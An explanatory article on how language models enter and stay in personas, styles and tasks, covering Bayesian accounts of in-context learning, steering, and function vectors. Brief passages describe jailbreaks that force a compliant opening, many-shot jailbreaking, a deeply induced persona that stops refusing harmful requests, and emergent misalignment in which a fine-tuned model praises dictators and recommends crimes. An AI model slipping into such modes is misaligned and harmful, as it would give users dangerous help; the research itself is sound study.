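# Mode switching in language models: how personas, styles and tasks persist across a conversation

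## What a mode is, and how a model that rereads its context can stay in one

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and during a conversation they can take on a persona, style or task and keep it for a long time. Suppose a user asks an assistant to talk like a pirate, trades a few jokes with it, and then asks whether a home office is tax-deductible. The assistant may well answer as a pirate, although the tax question didn't call for it.

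A mode is a coherent pattern of behaviour, such as the pirate voice, that shapes many outputs at once and that the context can switch on or off. The context is all the text the model receives at a given moment, including earlier messages. A turn is one user message and the model's reply.

A mode affects more of a model's behaviour than a one-off instruction does. "Translate this sentence into French" changes one reply, while the pirate persona changes the greeting, the vocabulary, the metaphors and the way the model turns down a request, even on subjects the user had not thought of when setting it up. A style can have equally broad effects without a character, so a model told to be terse will shorten both a recipe and a legal summary. A model can also pick up a task without any instruction. If the context lists a few English words, each followed by its French equivalent, and ends on an English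 word, the model will usually supply the French. This is in-context learning, in which examples or instructions in the context change the model's behaviour while the network itself stays the same. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe it as the ability to "carry on in the same vein", and they trace role play to the same ability.

Some experimental evidence supports treating a mode as more than the collection of answers it produces. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to train an impolite persona out of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, using methods designed for deleting facts. One method cut the share of words in the original rude answers that the model could still predict from 0.979 to 0.800, and a stricter measure of verbatim recall from 0.219 to 0.042. Yet the model's forgetting score rose only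 from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100, where 100 means that a judge sees no trace of the persona. The model had partly lost particular rude answers and produced other rude ones. This was a small diagnostic test on one model and one persona, but the result is what we would expect if the persona is a way of answering and the answers are only samples of it. Li and colleagues also distinguish the persona from the system prompt that elicits it, since many differently worded prompts can produce the same behaviour.

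Modes differ in depth as well as breadth. A model that talks like a pirate but gives correct tax advice is still a helpful assistant and has changed only its style. The difference in depth matters for safety. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) cites work by Berczi and Kim in which a model playing Voldemort on top of its usual helpful character still refuses harmful requests, while a model in which the researchers had induced Voldemort more deeply does not. The paper reserves the word "persona" for a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits, and calls the shallower kind a role. Both fit the definition of a mode.

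### What the network computes

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model computes a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens so far:

P(next token | token 1, token 2, …, token n)

The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. A reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred of these steps, and the input to each step includes the tokens generated so far. Once the model has written "Arr", for example, it predicts every later token in the reply from a context that contains "Arr".

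Inside the network, each token becomes a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. Training sets the weights, which are fixed numbers that determine what each layer adds. The network applies the same weights to every token, whether the user typed it or the model generated it.

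Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. For each token the layer computes a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. A later token brings a query. The layer compares the query *q* with the key *k* of every token up to that point, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values *v*:

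weight on token i = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

result = Σᵢ (weight on token i) × vᵢ

Here *d* is the length of the key vector. Beckmann and Butlin give the example of the phrase "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries "Michael" across to "Jordan", where other parts of the network combine the two into a representation of the basketball player and retrieve his sport. Attention then carries the sport to "plays", where the model has to predict the next word.

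Keys and values do not change once the network has computed them, so the software stores them in the key-value cache and reuses them when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate links between the prediction at token 101 and earlier tokens (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier positions), and each link carries 128 numbers. If a pirate persona in turn two affects the answer about tax in turn nine, the effect has to travel along links like these.

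Researchers look for modes in a model's activations using directions, probes and steering. A direction is a line in the space of activations along which one property varies, such as how sycophantic the reply is. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations. In the simplest case, it computes the product h·v, which measures how far the activation vector *h* extends along a direction *v*. To steer the model, researchers replace *h* with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and watch whether its behaviour changes. Showing that the model's output depends on a property requires an intervention such as steering, because a probe can only show that the property is present in the activations.

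### The character a model plays by default

A network trained only to predict text has no fixed character. It has learned from novels, interviews, forum arguments and manuals, and will continue any of them. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus built an influential account on this idea, describing the model as a simulator and the characters in its text as simulacra that the simulator runs. The simulator is no more tied to any one character than the laws of physics are to a particular animal.

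Shanahan and colleagues gave the idea its best-known academic form a year later. They start from how engineers first built chat systems. The software puts a hidden script before the conversation, with a description of the assistant and some sample dialogue, so the most plausible continuation is what that character would reply. As the conversation grows, it adds to the description and can overwrite it, so a user can lead the model into a part its designers never intended. On this account, persistence needs no special mechanism. If a speaker in the script has talked like a pirate for eight turns, the most plausible continuation is more pirate talk from that speaker. They add that the model is closer to an improviser than to an actor who has studied a part. It keeps open a range of characters that fit the text so far, and each new line narrows the range. They decline to say whether the network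 represents any of these characters internally.

Developers of present-day assistants train the model further on dialogues after the first phase of training, so that it answers helpfully, accurately and safely by default. This produces the Assistant persona, which whoever deploys the model can adjust with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation and usually out of the user's sight. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the network learned many characters while learning to predict text, and that further training picks out and refines one of them. The three, who work at the AI company Anthropic, say that others had the idea before them and that they aimed to name it and collect the evidence.

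Some of that evidence is behavioural. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", which makes sense if the model is drawing on human characters and is hard to explain as a deliberate product of training. Other evidence comes from inside the network. Some features (directions that stand for a concept) are active when the network reads about sarcastic or secretive people, and injecting them makes the Assistant sarcastic or secretive. In training experiments, a model trained to write insecure code can start to express a wish to harm people, as though it had inferred what sort of character writes such code. This result comes from changing the weights, so by itself it is weak evidence about what happens within a conversation. But Marks and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that system prompts, examples in the context and training all shift the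 model along the same trait directions.

Their account also gives a reason why modes last. Some attacks force a model to begin its reply by agreeing to a harmful request. After that opening, the most likely character is one who complies, so the model keeps complying. The text is evidence about who is speaking, and other researchers have formalised this idea as Bayesian inference.

Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed it in its reasoning, denied it in its answer and then confirmed it again, which is not how any plausible character talks. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the network failing to portray a consistent Assistant. They may be right, but their account is hard to refute if it can explain behavior that doesn't fit as poor execution. They are unsure how complete the account is, and leave open whether the network might have aims of its own apart from the Assistant's.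 Studying modes requires only a weaker version, in which the model has a default character, the context can move the model away from it, and the text already written affects how the model behaves next.

### Where a mode could be between turns

It is not obvious what has changed in a model when it stays in pirate mode. A washing machine stays in its spin cycle because some part of it has changed position, but a model's weights are the same at the end of the conversation as at the start, and the model keeps nothing of its own between messages. According to Anthropic's *prompt caching* guide for Claude Code, its programming tool, the software sends the full context again with every request: the system prompt, all earlier messages and the new one.

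A mode should survive the loss of the key-value cache, although the cache seems a better candidate for carrying it because it holds the results of earlier processing. How long the cache is kept depends on cost. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* reference gives a default lifetime of five minutes, which restarts each time a request uses the cache. After that, the system has to process the whole prompt again. A user who returns to the pirate persona after a longer break should still find it there, even though the system has to rebuild the cache. Beckmann and Butlin explain that the same model running over the same transcript repeats essentially the same computation and produces an extremely similar cache, apart from small rounding differences. The software picks each token partly by chance, but the token then becomes part of the transcript, so the rebuilt cache takes it into account.

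Any hidden state that a mode involves is a function of the input. Philosophers disagree about how much persists from one step of a conversation to the next. Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect the steps, so the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the cache carries far more than the words do. In their example, Claude was asked to write a line that rhymed with one ending in "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" was active at the line break, before any of the second line was in the transcript. If the conversation moved to another server halfway through the line, the same model would rebuild the plan from the text, but a different model, which cannot use the first one's cache, might finish the line with "habit".

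These positions are compatible on this point, because the cache contains things that are not in the words, but the words and the weights together determine what it contains. A chess position is likewise determined by the moves played, yet a player does better to think about the position than to replay the game. It is still unknown whether the network computes something like a position for modes, a compact internal variable through which earlier text affects later replies, or whether it picks up many separate cues afresh for each reply.

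Shanahan and colleagues warn against assuming that such a variable exists whenever behaviour suggests one. In twenty questions, a model that has agreed to think of an object answers yes or no as if it had one in mind. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well. The context was identical both times, so no stored choice can have fixed the answer. Together with the rabbit example, this suggests that a network sometimes settles things in advance and sometimes only appears to, and that researchers have to look inside the network or intervene on it to tell which.

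The argument so far depends on knowing the model's full input, and a visible transcript can omit parts of it. A system prompt, for example, may tell the model to stay a pirate whatever happens. Software can also add text during the conversation. Claude Code inserts notices about changed files, as Anthropic explains, and when a user picks a new output style, it delivers the instructions as a message. A transcript can also show text that the model no longer receives, because Claude Code may replace the history of a long conversation with a summary.

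Many models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic says that whether this text stays in the context on later turns depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models keep it by default, while some older models lose it when the user sends the next ordinary message. Developers who use Claude through its API receive the reasoning in encrypted form and return it with each message. Anthropic notes that if they drop a block, the model no longer sees it. This matters in twenty questions, where, as Shanahan and colleagues remark, a model could easily commit to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue. The choice would then exist as text that the other player cannot see.

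Finally, someone with access to the network can change its behaviour by editing its activations or cache, without changing the text. Anyone who wants to show that a mode is stored outside the context has to rule out all of these.

### Three meanings of persistence

When researchers report that a behaviour "persists", they may mean that it repeats, that it outlasts whatever set it off, or that something inside the network stays active, and each of these claims needs its own test.

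Carryover means that a behaviour in one turn makes the same behaviour more likely in the next. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measure it by marking each turn of a conversation according to whether a behaviour, such as a refusal, is present or absent. From the counts they estimate how often the behaviour follows itself and how often its absence follows its absence, and add the two:

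P(present | present) + P(absent | absent)

If the previous turn makes no difference, the behaviour has the same probability *p* in either case, so the two terms are *p* and 1 − *p*, which sum to exactly 1. A sum above 1 means that the conversation tends to stay as it is, but it doesn't show that one turn influenced the next. Simhi and colleagues place similar questions next to each other, so a run of hard questions can produce a run of wrong answers even if no answer influences another. A stricter test holds the questions fixed and changes only the earlier replies.

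Hysteresis, a term from physics, is the effect that remains after its cause has been withdrawn. The comparison is with a context that never contained the cause. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, gives a model a multiple-choice question such as whether toads are frogs (they are), has a user insist on a wrong option over several turns, and then has the user take it back or ask for a fresh start. The measure is a subtraction:

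gap = P(wrong option after the withdrawal) − P(same wrong option in a clean context)

The clean context matters because models are prone to some wrong answers even without any pressure. In the opening example, the pirate's answer about tax would not count as hysteresis, because the user never ended the pirate game. To test for hysteresis, the user would have to say that the game is over, and the researcher would compare the model's next answer with one from a conversation that never included the pirate.

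"Withdrawn" can mean different things here. When a user says "stop", the request stays in the context along with every reply that obeyed it. A researcher could instead delete the request and leave the replies, which would show whether the model's own pirate talk is enough to keep it going. Shnaidman infers the leftover effect from behaviour alone and posits no internal memory. One might expect this kind of hysteresis from a system that rereads everything and gives old text too much weight.

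Internal persistence is the claim that a representation of the mode stays active from token to token. To test it, a researcher trains a probe for the mode and reads it at every position, including those where the model is processing the user's words. The researcher then steers along the same direction to check that the representation affects behaviour. The probe reading alone can mislead, because a question about the history of piracy will presumably activate representations related to pirates even in a model that answers like an encyclopaedia.

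Behaviour can also persist while the representation does not. In a preliminary experiment on one open model, Qwen 3 32B, Beckmann and Butlin found that activations on the user's words hardly depended on which persona had been giving the replies, although editing the cached activations of earlier replies did change the persona of the next one. If this holds more widely, the model would take up the persona again at the start of each reply, using the cached activations of its earlier replies, rather than keep it active throughout the conversation.

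## How the context selects a mode

The text has to determine which mode a model uses, usually without naming it, whether the model keeps that mode active through a whole conversation or takes it up afresh at each reply. For example, a model may have only "Arr" and a joke about rum to determine how it should answer a question about tax. The most developed explanation formalizes this process by treating the speaker, or the task under way, as a hidden concept that the model infers from the words so far.

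*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea for learning from examples. It starts from the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography tends to run from name to nationality to occupation, and a network predicts the next word better if it identifies the type of document early. The same skill applies to a list of examples. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's GPT-3 assigned the highest probability to "Polish" without being told the task.

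In symbols, let *x* be the context, *y* a possible continuation and *c* a concept. Then

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) · p(c | x)

Each concept has its own distribution over continuations, which also depends on the context, since what a pirate would answer depends on the question. The model's prediction is the average of these distributions, weighted by how probable each concept is given the text. Researchers often call the weight p(c | x) the model's belief in *c*, though "belief" need not mean anything more than this weight. On the Bayesian account, a model is in a mode when one concept has nearly all the weight, so the output follows that concept's distribution.

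### Adding up the evidence

The weights come from Bayes' rule:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) · p(c)

Here p(c) is the prior, the weight a concept has before the model reads anything, and p(x | c) is the likelihood, which measures how probable the text would be if the concept were the right one. For a choice between two concepts, say the pirate *c* and the ordinary Assistant *c′*, we can divide one version of the rule by the other and take logarithms:

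log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The left side is the log posterior odds. It equals the log prior odds plus the evidence in the text. If the context consists of *N* examples that are independent of each other once the concept is fixed, the evidence splits into a sum:

log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)] = Σᵢ log [p(xᵢ | c) / p(xᵢ | c′)]

A line that is three times as likely from a pirate as from the Assistant adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the total, while a line that is equally likely from both adds nothing. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−L)), converts a total *L* back into a probability. Its graph is S-shaped, nearly flat when *L* is far from zero in either direction and steepest at *L* = 0, where the probability is one half.

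In a real biography, "German" does not lead on to "Mahatma Gandhi", so when a prompt lists examples, each join between them counts as evidence against the right concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept still becomes the most probable as examples accumulate, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the joins take away. The relative weight of the other concepts then shrinks exponentially. If each example favours the right concept by 0.5 on average, for instance, twenty examples reduce another concept's relative weight to e^(−10), or about one in 22,000.

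The proof covers an artificial training distribution, in which simple statistical processes generate the documents. It assumes that the network has learned this distribution perfectly and that the concept in the prompt appeared in its training data. Small networks trained on synthetic text learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more examples and with longer ones. This ability depended on hidden concepts in the training text. Next-word prediction can therefore give rise to concept inference, but the proof does not show whether it does so in a large model trained on the internet.

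### An equation for taking on a persona

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied the account to models that people use. They used five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions, each of which presents a statement and asks whether the model would say such a thing. Each set describes a different persona, defined by psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism or the belief that life has no meaning. The persona's answer is "yes" to half of the questions in each set and "no" to the other half, so a model can't imitate the persona just by agreeing with everything.

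They placed up to 128 shots in the context before a new test question. Each shot was an example question with the answer the persona would give. They then measured the probability the model gave to the persona's answer to the test question. In the same runs, they steered the model by taking the average difference in activations between the persona's answers and the opposite answers, and adding a multiple *m* of this direction at one layer. For each model and persona, they tested 25 shot counts at each of 29 steering strengths, and averaged each combination over 100 random sequences of examples.

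To get an equation they needed to say how fast evidence grows. For independent examples it should grow in proportion to *N*. Earlier work on many-shot jailbreaking had found slower, power-law learning, so they multiplied the evidence by a discount of N^(−α), which makes it grow as N^(1−α). Steering adds a fixed amount to the log odds whatever the text contains, and they therefore treat it as a change to the prior. The fitted equation is

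log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where *b* is the log prior odds without steering, *a* is the effect of one unit of steering, *γ* sets the strength of the evidence, and *α* controls how quickly further examples lose force. Setting the left side to zero gives the number of shots at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

N*(m) = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

The probability of the persona's answer followed an S-curve when plotted against N^(1−α), and steering shifted the curve left or right. For Llama-3.1-8B, the equation's predictions for held-out data correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The correlation was 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B, two other small models. It was also 0.98 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, though that model adopted the personas after only a few examples. The predicted switch points correlated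 with the observed ones at 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

These figures are impressive, but the held-out data differed from the fitted data only in steering strength. Bigelow and colleagues withheld some strengths, usually three neighbouring ones at a time, so the equation was always fitted to the same persona, with the same numbers of shots, at other strengths. Fitting it to one persona and predicting another, or fitting it to 16 shots and predicting 128, would have been a much harder test.

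They also ran a task with no persona, in which the model labelled sentences of financial news as positive, neutral or negative after seeing examples with the labels swapped. Llama-3.1-8B needed many more examples to learn the swapped labels, but the equation fitted nearly as well, at 0.96. The fit was somewhat worse, at 0.87, for traits the model already leans towards, such as an interest in science. The equation seems to describe how examples lead a model to adopt any pattern it initially disfavours, whether or not that pattern is a persona.

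### Why a gradual change looks sudden

To illustrate the equation with invented numbers, suppose the log prior odds of a persona are −6, the evidence from *N* shots adds √N, and steering the model can add 2.

| Shots | Log odds | Probability of the persona | Log odds, steered | Probability, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | −4 | 1.8% |
| 9 | −3 | 4.7% | −1 | 26.9% |
| 16 | −2 | 11.9% | 0 | 50.0% |
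| 25 | −1 | 26.9% | 1 | 73.1% |
| 36 | 0 | 50.0% | 2 | 88.1% |
| 49 | 1 | 73.1% | 3 | 95.3% |
| 64 | 2 | 88.1% | 4 | 98.2% |
| 100 | 4 | 98.2% | 6 | 99.8% |

Without steering, the switch comes at 36 shots, because √36 = 6. The first nine shots raise the probability by less than five percentage points, while going from 25 to 49 shots raises it by 46. Each of these later shots adds less to the log odds than each of the first nine, so the jump comes entirely from converting log odds into a probability. The switch looks even sharper to someone who sees only the model's most likely answer, which changes only at shot 36. A tester who stopped at 16 shots would conclude that the model mostly does not adopt the persona.

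Steering worth +2 reduces the evidence needed for the switch from 6 to 4, which moves the switch from 36 shots to 16. Cutting the required evidence by a third cuts the number of examples by more than half because evidence grows more slowly than the number of shots. For the same reason, training that lowered the log prior odds from −6 to −12 would move the switch from 36 shots to 144.

In the experiments, steering followed the equation only within limits. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards chance, even when the context contained many examples. On another small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at any strength.

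### Narrow examples, broad behaviour

In these experiments, the shots and the test question came from the same set, so a model could do well by learning only how to answer that kind of question. A mode is supposed to affect behavior beyond the examples that induced it, and the best-known case of this is emergent misalignment.

The insecure-code result described earlier, which *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) credits to Betley and colleagues, came from fine-tuning, or further training on a small dataset. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), after training on 6,000 examples the model praises dictators and recommends crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Presenting the same faulty code as material for a security course largely removes the effect. Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that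 a similar effect can occur without fine-tuning, when the narrow examples are in the context.

The Bayesian account explains both the spread and the control. Someone who slips security holes into code without warning is more likely to be malicious or careless than conscientious, and a malicious person will give bad advice on other subjects too. So the code raises the weight of a concept that also covers medicine and politics. In the control, the code is for a course, and a conscientious teacher would write the same code. The likelihood ratio therefore drops towards one, and the code is little evidence of malice. If examples in context work the same way, putting a sentence of innocent explanation before them should weaken their effect.

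There is also some evidence that the concept exists in the model before anyone provides the examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a small set of directions, shared by four unrelated kinds of bad training data, in a model that had not yet been trained on any of them. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment that rose with the amount added, up to 45.4%. The second result matters more for conversations, because it means the original weights can already produce the behaviour. It does not establish that examples in the context work through the same directions.

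### Instructions, topics and the model's own replies

Examples set a mode slowly. A single sentence such as "You are a pirate" should be worth many examples, because text that opens with it rarely continues in the voice of a helpful assistant. It is hard to say how many examples, because researchers have mostly studied these triggers separately. One could compare them by measuring how far each moves the log odds of the same persona in the same model.

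Even an explicit instruction has to overcome the model's default character. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) describes cases in which a model fails to follow the persona in its system prompt, and attributes the failure to the default Assistant, which acts as a prior. The remedy is to run the same model with the intended system prompt and with a default one, then amplify the difference that the intended prompt makes to the output. In terms of the log odds, this gives the instruction more weight without lengthening it.

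A topic is usually much weaker evidence for a mode than an instruction is. A question about the history of piracy could be put to a historian, a novelist or the ordinary Assistant, and it hardly favours a pirate over any of them. Topics do change what a model represents, though, and can do so quickly. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tracked this in Llama-3.1-8B as it read short synthetic stories. After each sentence they asked the model to rate, from 0 to 10, how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was so far, and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. In one story the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole, and the sadness rating rose when he found frightened creatures trapped further down. Both changes reversed when he rescued them.

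To test whether the model came up with the ratings only when asked, the researchers gave it the story alone and trained linear probes on its activations at the end of each sentence. On stories the probes had not seen, the probes predicted the emotion ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the relevant information was present before any question about emotion.

Steering towards one emotion also changed the ratings of related emotions. Steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The closer two emotions were in a map built from the ratings, the more steering towards one tended to raise the other (a correlation of 0.65). The probe directions were better for reading than for steering. When the researchers added one at a single layer, later layers cancelled the change, so they had to steer seven layers at once. Directions taken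 from differences in average activations worked at a single layer.

In the persona experiments, every example pointed the same way, so belief could only rise. In a story the evidence can change direction, and the ratings show that belief reverses with it, even though the fall into the hole is still in the context. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to talk a model out of a mode. But *Stories in Space* did not compare these endings with stories in which nothing bad had happened, so a trace of the earlier sadness could have remained. It also measured only beliefs about the story as a whole, not whether those beliefs changed the model's own manner.

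A model that follows Bayes' rule can settle into a mode because of chance variation in its own replies. Suppose it gives equal weight to a pirate and the Assistant, and that the pirate would use pirate talk in 90% of replies and the Assistant in 10%. If the next reply contains pirate talk, the weight on the pirate rises to 90%. If it doesn't, the weight falls to 10%. The Bayesian account therefore predicts some carryover within a single conversation. But the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average weight on the pirate is still 50%. Over many conversations, the model's own replies should not favour one mode over another, because they contain no new information.

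Statisticians call this the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested it in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* by giving models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, data from simple random processes and having them generate more. The property held in short runs, but the average prediction drifted in longer ones. Across the models, they found enough violations to reject the claim that in-context learning is Bayesian.

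The drift does not always last. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. The average prediction shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, which is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't guarantee it. When they put five independently sampled answers into the prompt at the start, most of the drift disappeared. The first few replies in a conversation may therefore matter most, although holding a conversation is very different from repeatedly answering one multiple-choice question.

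A model's earlier answers also help keep it consistent. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring above one threshold or another. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers contradicted each other in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked within one conversation, contradictions fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in thirty for Gemma 4 31B. They suggest that separate conversations lack a shared representation for the answers to draw on. If so, some opinions that look stable within a conversation are stable only because the model can see its earlier answers.

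### Does the network apply Bayes' rule?

A correlation of 0.98 makes it tempting to conclude that somewhere in the network there is a prior, a likelihood and a step that combines them. The S-curve is poor evidence for this, because a language model would tend to produce one anyway. Its last operation turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. With two possible answers, the probability of the first is

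p(first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)))

where *s₁* and *s₂* are the scores. This is a sigmoid of the difference between them. Anything that raises the difference steadily will trace out an S, including a mechanism that copies earlier answers and represents no concepts at all.

The finding that the effects of examples and steering add up is more informative. In the experiments, steering mostly shifted the curve sideways. If it had made each example count for more, the curve would have become steeper. This rules out some mechanisms, but not one that simply adds up scores. Nobody measured belief separately from behaviour, and the equation treats the probability of the persona's answer as the belief in the persona. The discount *α* is also awkward, because an ideal reasoner with independent examples would not need one. Bigelow and colleagues included it because models learn more slowly than such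 a reasoner would. One possible defence is that similar examples partly repeat each other, but then the equation should predict more discounting for repetitive examples than for varied ones.

Filbry and colleagues acknowledge that the equation fits averages better than raw data, which matters when predicting a particular conversation. If some sequences of examples flip the model at 20 shots and others at 50, the average will climb smoothly between the two, although no single conversation does. Another difficulty is that the order of examples makes no difference in a sum, but Filbry and colleagues cite work by Kossen and colleagues in which models weighted evidence according to its position in the context.

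The equation is still useful because it can predict when a model will switch, even though it doesn't describe how the network does it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) defends Bayesian models of systems that only roughly approximate Bayesian inference, arguing that it is worth knowing where a system departs from the ideal. Cognitive scientists use Bayesian models of people in the same way.

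A direct test of the mechanism requires a case where the correct posterior is known. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, created such cases by training small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on artificial sequences. In one case, each sequence records rolls of a die drawn from a fixed set of biased dice, and the network predicts the next roll. After every roll, Bayes' rule gives the exact probability that each die is the one being rolled. The researchers found one vector per die inside the network, and its activations were close to a weighted mixture of these vectors, with weights that matched the exact probabilities. This is the best evidence that a network trained only to predict can represent something like a posterior.

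Yan and colleagues then examined the persona experiments of Bigelow and colleagues in a pretrained model and found that the mixture weights rose with the evidence, much as a posterior would. This comparison can only be loose because no one knows the true prior for psychopathy in Llama. Their small networks also handled dice that were not in the collection, using activations almost at right angles to the stored vectors, so they did more than select a known concept. When a user invents a character with odd rules, the model may need this other kind of inference, which the sum over known concepts leaves out.

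Large models do badly when asked to update beliefs explicitly without written reasoning. In one of Filbry and colleagues' tests, a model had to identify one of eight invented classes of protein from experimental results, with every probability it needed in the prompt. Without written reasoning, the models were far from the correct posterior after a few results. By the end they had put over 30 percentage points less probability on the right class, on average, than an ideal reasoner choosing its own experiments. With reasoning switched on, recent models came close to the exact answer, mostly by writing out Bayes' rule and doing the arithmetic. Current models know the rule, but they apply it best in text, which tells us little about what happens inside the network when a model adopts a persona. The failures without reasoning count against the literal version of the account, though not decisively,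 since a network could weigh concepts sensibly and still be unable to report the weights.

The largest gap is that the persona experiments allow only two concepts, the persona and its complement, which Bigelow and colleagues name as a limitation. Even the experiment with swapped labels, which had three possible answers, compared only two ways of labelling. Grouping all the alternatives to a persona together is harmless for a yes/no question about narcissism, but in a conversation it hides most of what one would want to know. Pirate talk could come from a pirate, an actor or an assistant humouring its user, and the three would respond very differently to a request for help with a robbery. The yes/no answers also don't show whether the examples have changed the underlying character or only given the Assistant a role to play.

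A model that stops acting as the Assistant can also shift into one of several modes. In experiments reported in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers gave models a role in the system prompt, asked them questions about themselves and steered them away from the Assistant. In some replies the model presented itself as a human with a name and memories, in others as a piece of software called something like "Echo", and under strong steering some replies turned mystical. Different models had different tendencies. An equation that represents "not the Assistant" with a single number can predict when a model is likely to leave its default character, but not which of these modes it will adopt.

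## The directions inside a network that mark a task or a persona

To see what changes inside a network when it switches modes, researchers compare the model's activations in and out of a mode and look for a direction that separates them. Simple tasks are the easiest to start with because their answers are either right or wrong.

### Vectors that carry a task

In October 2023 two groups independently reported that a model condenses the examples in its context into a single vector. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". They proposed that the earlier layers work out the rule and store it at the final arrow as a vector θ, and that the later layers apply θ to the query without going back to the examples. To test this, they had to separate θ from both the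 examples and the query:

1. They ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", so that θ could contain nothing about corn.
2. They copied the activations at the last arrow after a chosen layer.
3. They ran the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrote the arrow's activations at the same layer with the copy.

Across 18 tasks and seven open models, using the vector in place of the examples kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with the examples in view. With neither, the figure was 10–20%. A middle layer worked best in every model.

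When the examples and the inserted vector represented different tasks, the model usually followed the vector. In one test, the examples showed verbs changed to the past tense while the vector came from examples of the "-ing" form, and the model gave the correct "-ing" form for 95% of verbs. In two other pairings, it followed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. All of these tasks had one-token answers, though, and Hendel and colleagues did not explain how the network forms or uses the vector.

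Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of the network that carry the task. Only attention can move information from the examples to the final token, and each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side. The researchers recorded each head's average output at the final token over prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers so that the examples taught nothing, replaced the output of one head with its recorded average, and measured

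effect of the head = P(right answer | head replaced) − P(right answer | head unchanged)

GPT-J has six billion parameters and 448 heads. Its function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs, on that task, of the ten heads with the largest average effect. Adding such a vector to a model's activations on a prompt with no examples raised accuracy, averaged over six tasks, from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the larger Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples.

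The vectors also worked in ordinary prose. GPT-J continued the phrase 'The word "daily" means' with "every day", but with the English–French vector added, it wrote "tous les jours". After a similar prompt, it continued in French for the rest of the sentence, although the vector came from examples that translated only single words. This looks somewhat like a mode, but the researchers added the vector again at every new token, so they didn't test whether the French would persist without it.

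### Whether the vector recreates the model's own state

A vector that changes a model's task when added may not recreate the state the model reaches by itself. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether it does, using a function vector for past tenses in a Qwen model and one for English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model.

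They started from prompts with shuffled examples. As a reference, they replaced the final token's activations with those from the correct prompt, at one layer and every layer after it, and the models then chose the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The function vector achieved 54% of that gain in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but only when it was 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference between the activations on a shuffled prompt and on a correct one. Shrunk to the length of that difference, it achieved less than 2%. Inserting the real activations from the correct prompt at that one layer alone did no better.

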